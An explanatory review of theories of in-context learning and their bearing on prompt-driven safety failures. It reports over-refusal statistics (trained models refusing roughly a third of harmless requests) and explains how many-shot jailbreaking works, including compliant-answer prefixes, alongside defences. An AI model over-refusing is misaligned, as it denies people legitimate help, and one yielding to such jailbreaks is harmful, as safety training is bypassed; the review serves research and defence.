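# In-context learning as retrieval, and whether that explains safety failures caused by examples in the prompt

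## Learning from examples in the prompt, and how it can go wrong

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or a way of behaving from its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, someone who wants to sort customer messages can give the model a few messages with their categories, followed by a new message, and the model will usually continue the pattern. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot, and the final item, which the model has to answer, is called the query. In-context learning is useful because it requires no training, but this also makes it a safety problem, since a model can pick up harmful behaviour from a prompt as easily as it picks up a way to sort messages.

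How in-context learning works is still an open question, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models that sorts the proposed explanations into rival camps. In a retrieval account, the model compares the query with earlier parts of the prompt and copies what followed the best matches. In other accounts, the model forms a summary of the task, updates an estimate of which task it faces, or runs something like a small training step.

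### A prompt with made-up labels

Here is a short prompt of the kind that researchers use to study this:

```
The train was late and the heating had failed -> bar
We sang the whole way home -> foo
My parcel turned up crushed -> bar
The new bakery is a delight -> foo
Nobody answered the phone for an hour ->
```

The right continuation is "bar". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses prompts like this one, mostly with four to twelve demonstrations, in its experiments on three language models of three to four billion weights each.

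The model has to infer from the examples that "foo" goes with a nice day out, because nothing in its training links the two and the prompt never states the link. It has to recognize that every line consists of a sentence, an arrow and a label, that there are only two labels, and that the label depends on the sentence's mood, not its length or subject. It then has to work out which label goes with which mood and classify a sentence that isn't among the examples.

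The labels are nonsense because, with "positive" and "negative", a model could get the last line right just from knowing English, without using the other four. A model's prior is what it would answer before seeing any demonstrations, and it is almost no help when the labels are meaningless. In one of their prompt sets, Gao and Gao made the sentences meaningless too. Three invented words ending in -om have the label "quil", and three ending in -ak have the label "zorp".

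### Inside a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that, at any depth, holds the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component contributed.

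Each layer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position on its own, and attention heads, which move information between positions. Attention heads matter more here because the answer on the last line has to come from earlier lines. Qwen3-4B, one of Gao and Gao's three models, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in all.

An attention head performs a weighted read over the positions up to and including the current one. From the vector at the current position it computes a query, roughly a description of what to look for. From each position it can read, it computes a key, which is what the query gets compared with, and a value, which is what the head will copy if the match is good. (The field uses "query" in two senses. This one is a vector, and every position has one. The query of a prompt is its last item.)

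The head compares the query with each key to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The weights are all positive and add up to one. The head mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the residual stream.

Suppose a head at the last arrow of the prompt above has only three positions to read, with these invented scores:

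| Position | Score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bar" after a complaint | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| first word of the prompt | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| "foo" after a compliment | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The head copies mostly "bar". The table includes the first word because the weights have to add up to one. When no word is useful to a head, it must still put its attention somewhere, and Gao and Gao found that heads often put it on the first word.

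If the prompt includes a second complaint with its own "bar", also scoring 2, the two "bar" positions together receive 0.80 of the weight. A third raises the total to 0.86. Each matching example increases the total weight on "bar", but by less than the one before. This calculation assumes that the scores stay the same as the prompt grows, which may not be true in a real model.

A single attention head can perform a specific task. The best-known type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it.

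### Measuring an answer and finding what produced it

At the last position, the model turns its final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the right answer, "bar", has probability 0.60 and the wrong one, "foo", has 0.08, then "bar" is 7.5 times as likely and the margin is the logarithm of 7.5, or about 2 nats. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative margin means the wrong one is more likely.

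Probabilities can mislead about what a component does, although they are easier to read than logits. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the difference in logits (for two single-token answers, the same as the margin) to other measures. However, they warn that damaging a model tends to bring the answers' logits closer together, so if the wrong answer was ahead, the damage can look like an improvement.

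To find out which components an answer depends on, researchers interfere with them. The blunter method is ablation, which means switching a component off or replacing its output with an average to see what changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that setting the output to zero, the crudest version, can push the network into states it would not normally reach, so the resulting damage is poor evidence of the component's ordinary job. Averages are less disruptive, but redundancy is a problem with either version. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then make up for part of the loss, about 70% of it in one study. Removing an important head may therefore have little effect. Some heads make the right answer less likely, and removing those raises the score.

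Activation patching is more selective than ablation. An activation is any intermediate result, such as the output of one head. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves an activation from the first run and puts it into the second. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If moving one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Ablating the same component might have made the answer worse for a reason unrelated to the landmark, such as the component also detecting that the sentence is in English. Gao and Gao applied patching to prompts containing labelled sentences. They replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, kept its label, and traced which activations carried the change to the answer.

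The result can also depend on the direction of the patch. Putting an altered activation into an intact run tests whether the model needed the original, while putting an intact activation into an altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. For example, if either of two heads could do the job alone, altering one in an intact run changes nothing, but restoring either one in an altered run repairs the answer. Barez and colleagues note that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

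### Base models, post-trained models and refusal

Pretraining a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a dangerous question with an answer. Post-training, which uses supervised examples and reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

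Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured the difference by training three base models to refuse. The table gives results for the strongest of their three methods, preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. WildJailbreak has harmful requests written to avoid refusal. The version of XSTest they used has 250 harmless requests that look alarming.

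| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

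Refusal is a matter of degree. The trained Llama model almost never answered StrongREJECT requests but still answered more than a fifth of the WildJailbreak requests, and all three trained models refused about a third of the harmless ones. Plain imitation of good answers helped much less on WildJailbreak, lowering the share of requests Llama answered only from 55.5% to 47.8%. Base Qwen's low StrongREJECT figure may not reflect refusal, because some of those requests are written in cipher or without vowels, and a model that can't decode them may produce nothing harmful.

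Training seems to affect refusal more than model size does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared many models and found that refusal behaviour varies less within a model family than across families, even over several generations and sizes. It attributes this to post-training objectives. Gan and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in 2025 arguing that post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which is enough to start a refusal but leaves the model's harmful knowledge intact. If so, a prompt full of answers that open with cheerful agreement influences the same tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

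There is some evidence that the mechanism for learning from examples also survives post-training. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model were still mainly responsible for carrying labels from the demonstrations to the answer. This result covers only one model on a harmless task, but it gives some reason to think that findings about base models are relevant to the assistants people use.

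### What goes wrong

The mildest failure is instability. Gan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhao and others that accuracy depends heavily on the order and formatting of the demonstrations, and the choice of demonstrations matters too. Averages can hide this instability. When Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations, the mean margin did not change, but on half of the prompts the margin shifted by more than a nat, changing the odds by a factor of more than 2.7.

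Examples in the prompt can also lead models to use labels contrary to their meaning. If the examples label every sentence about animals "food" and every sentence about food "animal", some models label new sentences the same way, while others still label them by what the words mean. Whether using the swapped labels counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted, but it shows that a prompt can override what a model learned in training.

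The serious case is when examples in the prompt lead to harmful behaviour. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) starts from a 2024 finding about many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt containing hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers can lead a safety-trained model to answer another harmful question. The success rate grows predictably as the prompt gets longer.

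### Why the mechanism matters for safety

Developers test prompts one at a time, but Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, never that it lacks one. They add that guaranteeing behaviour beyond the tested inputs requires some understanding of what produces it. This clearly applies to long prompts, because nobody can test every mixture of examples at every length.

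Understanding the mechanism correctly would let us predict which prompts are dangerous. If the model copies from the examples most like the query, harmful answers about picking locks should have the most effect on further questions about locks, and a few well-matched refusals should compete with them. If the harmful answers work as evidence that this assistant will answer anything, the topic should matter much less.

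Explaining how examples in the prompt cause safety failures would also help show which defences hold up as prompts grow. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the attack as something like fine-tuning carried out by the prompt, so it adds a single fixed safety demonstration at the end. This substantially reduced the attack's success on the models tested. Other defences rely on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that adding demonstrations had divergent effects on two styles of system prompt, so a developer can't assume that the effects of examples and instructions simply add up.

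An account that works for short prompts can also fail on longer ones. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula, of the same kind as in the worked example above, to the share of attention that each head gives to matching labels. The formula did well on prompts with twelve demonstrations. For eighteen demonstrations, they set a target in advance of a median error below 0.07, but the error was 0.15 in one model and 0.13 in another. The formula predicted too much attention for more than nine heads in ten. Many-shot jailbreaks use hundreds of demonstrations, a much larger increase than the six added here.

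## The competing accounts and what each predicts

Retrieval accounts differ over what counts as a match between the query and an earlier part of the prompt. The strictest version requires an identical token. Looser versions use degree of similarity, or require only that the two inputs belong to the same class.

### Copying what followed the same token

The strict version is the rule that induction heads follow, which researchers write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the last token is "cat", and "sat" followed it earlier, so the rule predicts "sat".

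A transformer needs two attention heads in different layers to do this, because the useful position is the first "sat", and the token "sat" alone doesn't show that "cat" came before it.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads the token just before each position and copies its identity into that position's residual stream. The first "sat" now carries a record that "cat" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, at the final "cat", the induction head forms a query that amounts to "preceded by cat". This matches the key at the first "sat", so most of the attention goes there.
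3. The induction head copies the value it finds, which raises the logit of "sat".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a head that relied on a stored table of common word pairs wouldn't pass this test.

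In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a task well suited to the rule. Each prompt showed two images with random labels, then repeated one of the images. The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy. When induction heads formed, accuracy jumped to 99.99%, and the skill carried over to kinds of image the models had never seen.

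The rule does much worse on the "foo" and "bar" prompt. The final token there is an arrow, and the four earlier arrows are followed by "bar" twice and "foo" twice, so exact matching predicts that a label comes next but not which one. It does better on a jailbreak prompt where every harmful question gets an answer beginning with "Sure". The same marker opens the assistant's turn each time, so literal induction predicts "Sure" again whatever the questions were about.

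Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use a fuzzier version, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only has to resemble A. They propose that circuits of this kind account for most in-context learning. Their evidence for this is strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but mainly correlational in large ones. They measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which covers more than learning from demonstrations.

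### Weighted votes

The fuzzy idea becomes precise if each demonstration votes for its own label, with a weight that grows with its similarity to the query:

```
share of label A =  sum of exp(similarity), demonstrations with label A
                    ---------------------------------------------------
                    sum of exp(similarity), all demonstrations
```

If three demonstrations have similarities 2, 1 and 0 and labels A, B and B, the weights are the same as in the earlier attention example, and A gets 0.67. Adding three more copies of the middle demonstration raises B's total before normalization to 11.87, compared with 7.39 for A. A's share falls to 0.38 because the several fairly similar examples together outweigh the one close match.

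Statisticians call this kernel regression, and the kernel is the function that turns similarity into weight. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe attention as one case of it. Another is the nearest-neighbour kernel, which gives equal weight to a fixed number of the closest examples and ignores the rest. They replaced the last step of a model for tabular data with an explicit vote, and it performed about as well as existing models on 55 datasets. So a vote can be good enough for tables, but this isn't evidence that language models use one.

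The choice of kernel can change the prediction. If all the similarities in the example above double, A's share of the vote falls from 0.87 to 0.64 with the extra copies, so A still wins. If only the nearest neighbour counts, A wins however many copies the prompt contains. Unless researchers fix the kernel beforehand, the voting account can fit either result.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for such a vote in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They had it classify sentences as positive or negative, and used the attention weights of single heads to take a vote over the demonstrations' labels. For the best heads, the vote matched the model's prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the true label up to 86.4%. The model itself was right 89.6% of the time. If the vote and the model made unrelated mistakes,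 they would agree on only about 79% of sentences, so they seem to share some of their mistakes. But the researchers didn't alter the heads to see whether the predictions changed, so the heads might track the answer without producing it.

Pure voting also can't explain why long jailbreak prompts work better than short ones. If all the demonstrations have the same label, that label gets the whole vote after one example, and two hundred more make no difference. To explain the effect of length, the account needs something for the demonstrations to compete with, such as the model's prior or the attention that heads put on the first word.

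### Lookup by class

Gao and Gao traced a full circuit and describe the heads that read the labels in their prompts as, in effect, induction heads keyed on a class. In outline, the vector at each label token stores the class of the sentence before it, and later heads compare that with the class of the query. "Nobody answered the phone for an hour" therefore matches both "bar" lines because all three are complaints, even though they are about different things.

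Under class-keyed lookup, every complaint counts about equally, whether it concerns a train or a parcel. The prediction for jailbreaks depends on which classes the model uses. If the class is "question about locks", harmful answers on other subjects shouldn't match, but if it is "dangerous request", they all should. Deciding between these predictions requires measuring which classes the heads respond to.

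### A compact summary of the task

The function-vector account has the model compress the demonstrations into a description of the task and then apply that task to the query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such descriptions from several models. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the procedure went like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
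2. Make new prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the words, so that the demonstrations no longer show a task.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head, over many tasks.
4. Keep the heads with the largest average effect (10 of GPT-J's 448) and add up their averages for opposites. The sum is the function vector.

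The vector was added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | With the vector added | Shuffled demonstrations | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
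| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

These results show that a function vector is often enough to make a model perform a task. They don't show that demonstrations work only through the vector, and GPT-J's 57.5% leaves a lot unexplained. They also don't show how the model builds the vector, which could itself be a product of retrieval. The heads involved attend mostly to the demonstrations' answers, much as induction heads would, although some of them don't act like induction heads on other repeated text. The six tasks, which include plurals and capital cities, are also ones a model has plenty of chances to learn in pretraining, unlike an arbitrary pairing of complaints with "bar".

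### Evidence about which task this is

In the Bayesian account, a model learns many tasks and personas during pretraining, and the demonstrations in a prompt are evidence that shifts probability among them. The account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The first two lines follow the pattern of biographies, which go from names to nationalities, so "Polish" becomes a likely continuation.

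The arithmetic uses odds:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the demonstrations are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the odds start at 1000 to 1 against the hypothesis that the assistant answers anything, and each harmful answer in the prompt is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Each shot then doubles the odds in favor of the hypothesis, so its probability is 11% after seven shots, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen. A model can therefore look safe for a while and then change quickly.

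Real models respond more slowly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a formula in which repeated evidence counts for less:

```
log posterior odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)
```

Here N is the number of shots, b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount for repetition. Setting α to zero gives the calculation above, and raising it to 0.5 moves the crossover in that example from about ten shots to about a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues add a term for activation steering (pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction), which they treat as a change to the prior.

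The shift may also be more abrupt than the formula suggests. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes a model that averages over all candidate tasks from one that uses only the most probable task. The second model's behavior would jump when a new task became the most probable.

Xie and colleagues prove that, as demonstrations accumulate, the model's predictions become as accurate as possible. The proof requires the right task to differ enough from its alternatives and to be among the tasks the model already has. The second condition is hard to check. Even if no model learned "complaints are bar" in pretraining, one could argue that it learned to follow whatever pairing a list shows. If that argument is always available, it's hard to say which tasks the theory rules out.

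The Bayesian theory has an advantage over voting because it treats the inputs as evidence, as well as the labels. Han and colleagues admit that their voting account doesn't explain why models can tolerate random labels. In the Bayesian theory, even a wrongly labelled film review helps to show that the task is about film reviews. Xie and colleagues also found in-context learning in LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, so it doesn't require attention.

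### Something like a training step

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. According to the implicit gradient descent account, reading demonstrations has the same effect on the answer as one or more steps of this training, without changing the weights.

The simplest case is linear regression. Suppose the task is to predict y by multiplying x by an unknown number w. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct w is 2. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

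A vote also gives 6. It multiplies each demonstration's y by the product of its x and the query's x, adds the results and scales by 0.2: 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. The product measures similarity, so this is a weighted vote like the one above, without the division at the end. In this setting the two accounts are the same calculation. They differ when w doesn't start at zero, because gradient descent then weights each demonstration by the model's error on it. A demonstration that the model already gets right then adds nothing, although a plain vote would still count it in full.

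*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reports experiments suggesting that transformers trained on random linear-regression problems learn to implement gradient descent. Researchers disagree about whether language models do the same. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi separate the claim that some set of weights can run gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They argue that the evidence supports only the first claim.

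Shen and colleagues object to the view that in-context learning works by gradient descent. In a well-known hand-built construction, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of the matrices would have to be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices are nowhere near that. They also argue that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models are sensitive to order. This rules out only the batch version, because training on one example after another does depend on order. They also compared prompting with real training on LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) adds that many of the studies supporting the gradient descent view use synthetic data and concern gradient descent on a shallow model.

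Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a different kind of claim, which holds for language models too. A prompt changes the vector that enters an MLP, and a change to the MLP's first weight matrix could always have produced the same output. With single numbers, if the weight is 3 and the prompt raises the input from 2 to 4, the output is 12, and a weight of 6 with the original input also gives 12. For vectors, they derive the smallest such change to the matrix:

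```
ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²
```

Here W is the matrix, a is the input without the demonstrations and δ is what the demonstrations add to it. The model never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of such changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss, and that the result holds for any prompt, even with untrained weights. They get an exact match with a useful training step only for simplified attention with specially chosen weights. Their experiments use linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work.

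### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each account implies before any additions to it. Some entries come from the account's proponents, and the rest follow from its rule or formula.

| | Literal induction | Kernel voting | Class-keyed lookup | Function vector | Bayesian | Implicit gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the query | Only exact tokens matter | Closer examples count more | Only the class matters | Little effect once the task is clear | Matters only as evidence of the task | Closer examples count more |
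| Order | No effect | No effect | No effect | No clear prediction | No effect | No effect in a batch; some effect one at a time |
| Flipped labels | Model follows them | Model follows them | Model follows them | No clear prediction | Word meaning wins at first, then the labels | Gradual move towards the labels |
| More shots | Growth that levels off | No growth if the labels agree and nothing competes | Growth that levels off | Growth until the task is clear | S-shaped curve with a crossover | Gradual growth, as with more training |
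| Off-topic demonstrations | Full effect if the format repeats | Little effect | Full effect inside the class, none outside | Full effect if the task is the same | Full effect if they suggest the same task or persona | Some effect, weaker with distance |
| Who is shown speaking | Matters only if the match includes the speaker's marker | Matters only through similarity | Matters only if the class includes it | No clear prediction | Matters, as evidence about that speaker | No clear prediction |

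Most of the accounts predict that more demonstrations will have more effect, so a rising curve doesn't distinguish between them. The shape of the curve might, and fitted scaling laws provide evidence about it. Most also predict that order shouldn't matter, but it does. Han and colleagues say that no explanation they knew of took order into account. Xie and colleagues found that order mattered in their experiments, although their theory doesn't cover it. The objection that Shen and colleagues raise against gradient descent therefore applies equally to plain voting. Proponents of retrieval can explain the effect of order by letting attention heads favour nearby positions, but every version of retrieval can add this assumption, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

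Off-topic demonstrations distinguish the accounts better. If harmful answers about locks have their full effect on questions about poisons, that would count strongly against voting, but literal induction, a broad class and a Bayesian shift of persona would all remain possible. Changing the speaker would help distinguish these three. The same harmful answers could appear once as the assistant's own words and once as a villain's lines in a story the assistant is summarising. Only the Bayesian account directly predicts that the assistant's own words should matter much more, because they are better evidence of how this assistant behaves.

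### Accounts that can be true together

Some of these accounts answer different questions. Bigelow and colleagues refer to David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished among what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the parts that carry out that procedure. The Bayesian account is mostly about what the model computes. Voting and gradient descent are procedures, while induction heads and function vectors are closer to parts.

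A lookup can carry out a Bayesian update. If the heads add 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) to the margin for each matching demonstration, the odds double with every match, as in the example with 1000 to 1 against. If the heads add less for each further match because their attention is limited, the result would look like the discount in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues use.

Han and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of language, Bayesian predictions approach a kernel vote as demonstrations accumulate, apart from an error that depends on how unusual the task is. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that adjusting a model's parameters to the context and routing information through fixed parameters are both forms of kernel regression if the final step is linear, the features are fixed and the loss is squared error.

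Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. When the set contained few processes, the network pooled the whole sequence into a summary that identified the process, much like a function vector, but when it contained many, the network formed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. Both kinds of network came close to an ideal Bayesian predictor, though the two predictors made different assumptions about where the sequence came from. We therefore couldn't identify a network's mechanism just from evidence that its behaviour is near-Bayesian.

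Testing belief against copying is harder in a real language model. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid and on a ring. They argued that a copier should treat the two layouts alike, whereas a model that infers structure should need more evidence for the grid, which takes longer to describe. The model seemed to need more evidence for the grid, but walks on a ring and on a grid return to the same words at different rates, so a copier might not treat them alike either.

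Kowalyshyn and colleagues also moved activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other. This raised the probability of word pairs that the receiving prompt had never contained, but the activations could have carried an answer already copied from the first layout. Their steering test avoids this problem by using a general "grid minus ring" direction computed from separate prompts. Adding this direction recovered about 45% of the difference between the layouts, while random directions did almost nothing. They conclude that both processes probably operate at once and that the choice between believing and copying may be a "false dichotomy".

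### What counts as predictive power

If several accounts can be true together, fitting known results is only weak evidence for any one of them. An account has predictive power when it correctly predicts a result that wasn't used to build or fit it, and its rivals don't predict that result equally well.

Han and colleagues, for example, explain why demonstrations similar to the query help. Other researchers had already reported this effect in 2022, and the linear form of gradient descent also implies it. The explanation may be correct, but it isn't a successful prediction in this sense. The identity that Dherin and colleagues prove holds for every prompt and every set of weights, so no experiment on a model's behaviour could contradict it. It predicts nothing until someone adds a claim about what the weight changes look like.

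Bigelow and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of an unpleasant persona, such as a narcissist, while steering the model with various strengths. They fitted their formula at some strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation averaged 0.98 over five personas. This is a real prediction because those answers weren't used in the fit, but it's a fairly easy one because the fit had already covered the same range of shots. A saturating lookup with a prior might also produce similar curves, so the result doesn't single out the Bayesian account.

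Gao and Gao gave their softmax formula a harder test. They fitted it on prompts with two to six matching labels, then predicted how much attention each head would give to a single matching label. The median error was 0.07 in one model and 0.04 in another. The formula's failure on eighteen demonstrations also counts as evidence, because they set the target before seeing the results and couldn't loosen it afterwards.

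Researchers must also fix the adjustable parts of each account before seeing the result, because if they choose any of them afterwards, the account only describes the result. These parts include the sharpness of the kernel for voting, the list of classes for class-keyed lookup, and the prior and the set of personas for the Bayesian account.

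## Removing induction heads from trained models

If models learn from demonstrations mainly by literal copying, removing the induction heads should make the demonstrations nearly useless, while removing the same number of other heads should matter much less. If the function-vector account is right, the biggest loss should come from removing a different set of heads, the ones that carry the task summary. The Bayesian and implicit gradient descent accounts don't specify which heads are responsible for in-context learning, so this experiment can't support or undermine them.

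### The original evidence

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token. Before the change, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 nats lower.

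Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together by coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A one-layer transformer normally can't form an induction head, but it can if each head blends a token's key with the key of the token before it. With this change, one-layer models also improved at in-context learning, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.

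Olsson et al. switched off induction heads in small models. In models without MLPs, this removed almost all of the advantage in predicting later tokens over earlier ones. They considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where heads and MLPs can produce in-context learning together. For their full-scale models, they ran no ablations and relied on the training curves looking alike at every size, but they acknowledged that larger models have room for other mechanisms that might form at the same time as induction heads.

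Their measure also differs greatly from few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a query after a few demonstrations). In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better during the change at completing the name "Dursley" when it recurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Literal copying should produce both effects, but they are little evidence of whether a model can answer a query from ten labelled examples.

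In a model with 13 billion parameters, one attention head copied random sequences literally. In prompts with lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word in the line, the same head put about 65% of its attention from each colon on labels from earlier lines of the same kind. This complicates the later experiments, because a head can pass the test for literal copying and still match on categories in other prompts.

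### Large losses on few-shot tasks

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured how removing induction heads affects few-shot accuracy. To find these heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens four times and scored each head by how much attention it paid to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with averages. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

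In one task, the label is "Foo" for letters that alternate, such as X H X H, and "Bar" for random letters. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracy after ten demonstrations, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 1% removed | Random 3% removed |
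|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 94.6% | 96.3% |

Ordinary language tasks showed a similar pattern. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of ten demonstrations by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads.

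Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads in place and blocked them only from attending to tokens that had followed something of the same kind as the current token. On the letter task, doing this to the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% that came from removing them. The heads' contribution therefore seems to depend mostly on attending to these tokens.

These results support retrieval, but the models can't be solving the tasks by literal copying, because that gives no basis for choosing between two labels that both follow a colon. In the word-pair task, the prompts also left out demonstrations like "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark". The heads must be matching on something more general than the exact token, as Crosbie and Shutova conclude.

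### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random text, and a function-vector score, based on the patching procedure of Todd and colleagues.

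The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the rest had 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

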